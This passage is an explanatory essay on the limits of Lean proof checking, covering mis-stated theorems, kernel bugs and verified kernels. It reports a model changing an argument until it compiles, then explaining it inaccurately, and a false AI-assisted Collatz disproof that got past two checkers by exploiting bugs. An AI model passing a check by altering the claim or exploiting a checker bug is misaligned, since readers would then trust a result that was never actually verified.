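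Theorem statements are easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any proof of this version. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it.

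Some statements are also very long. Xena describes a statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. And a file that passes the check may not prove what a reader assumes. Of 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with verified code could easily think the main theorem had been checked.

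The same caution applies to explanations in ordinary language. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that a model translating a written argument into Lean may change it until it compiles. The kernel then confirms the changed version, but the original argument may still contain an error. A model could therefore prove a theorem correctly but hallucinate when explaining how the proof works.

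The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) concludes that second checkers have shown little benefit, since its author knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel missed. But when OpenAI helped Lean's developers search for more kernel bugs, nanoda caught every one they found. A second checker is therefore useful even here, though the two escape rates may not simply multiply.

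Lean's developers responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause an error, so the developers made a second version in Rust, called con-ron, which is unlikely to share that bug. Both accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner, who created con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

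Few other subjects can have a checker like this, because it needs a precise statement of the claim and rules that determine what follows from what. Some software qualifies, since engineers can specify what a program must do and prove that it does so. An invoice qualifies only partly, because arithmetic can show whether the items add up to the total, but not whether the customer received the goods. Adam Kalai's birthday doesn't follow from any axioms, so a program can only compare the date with a record, and somebody has to make sure the record is right.
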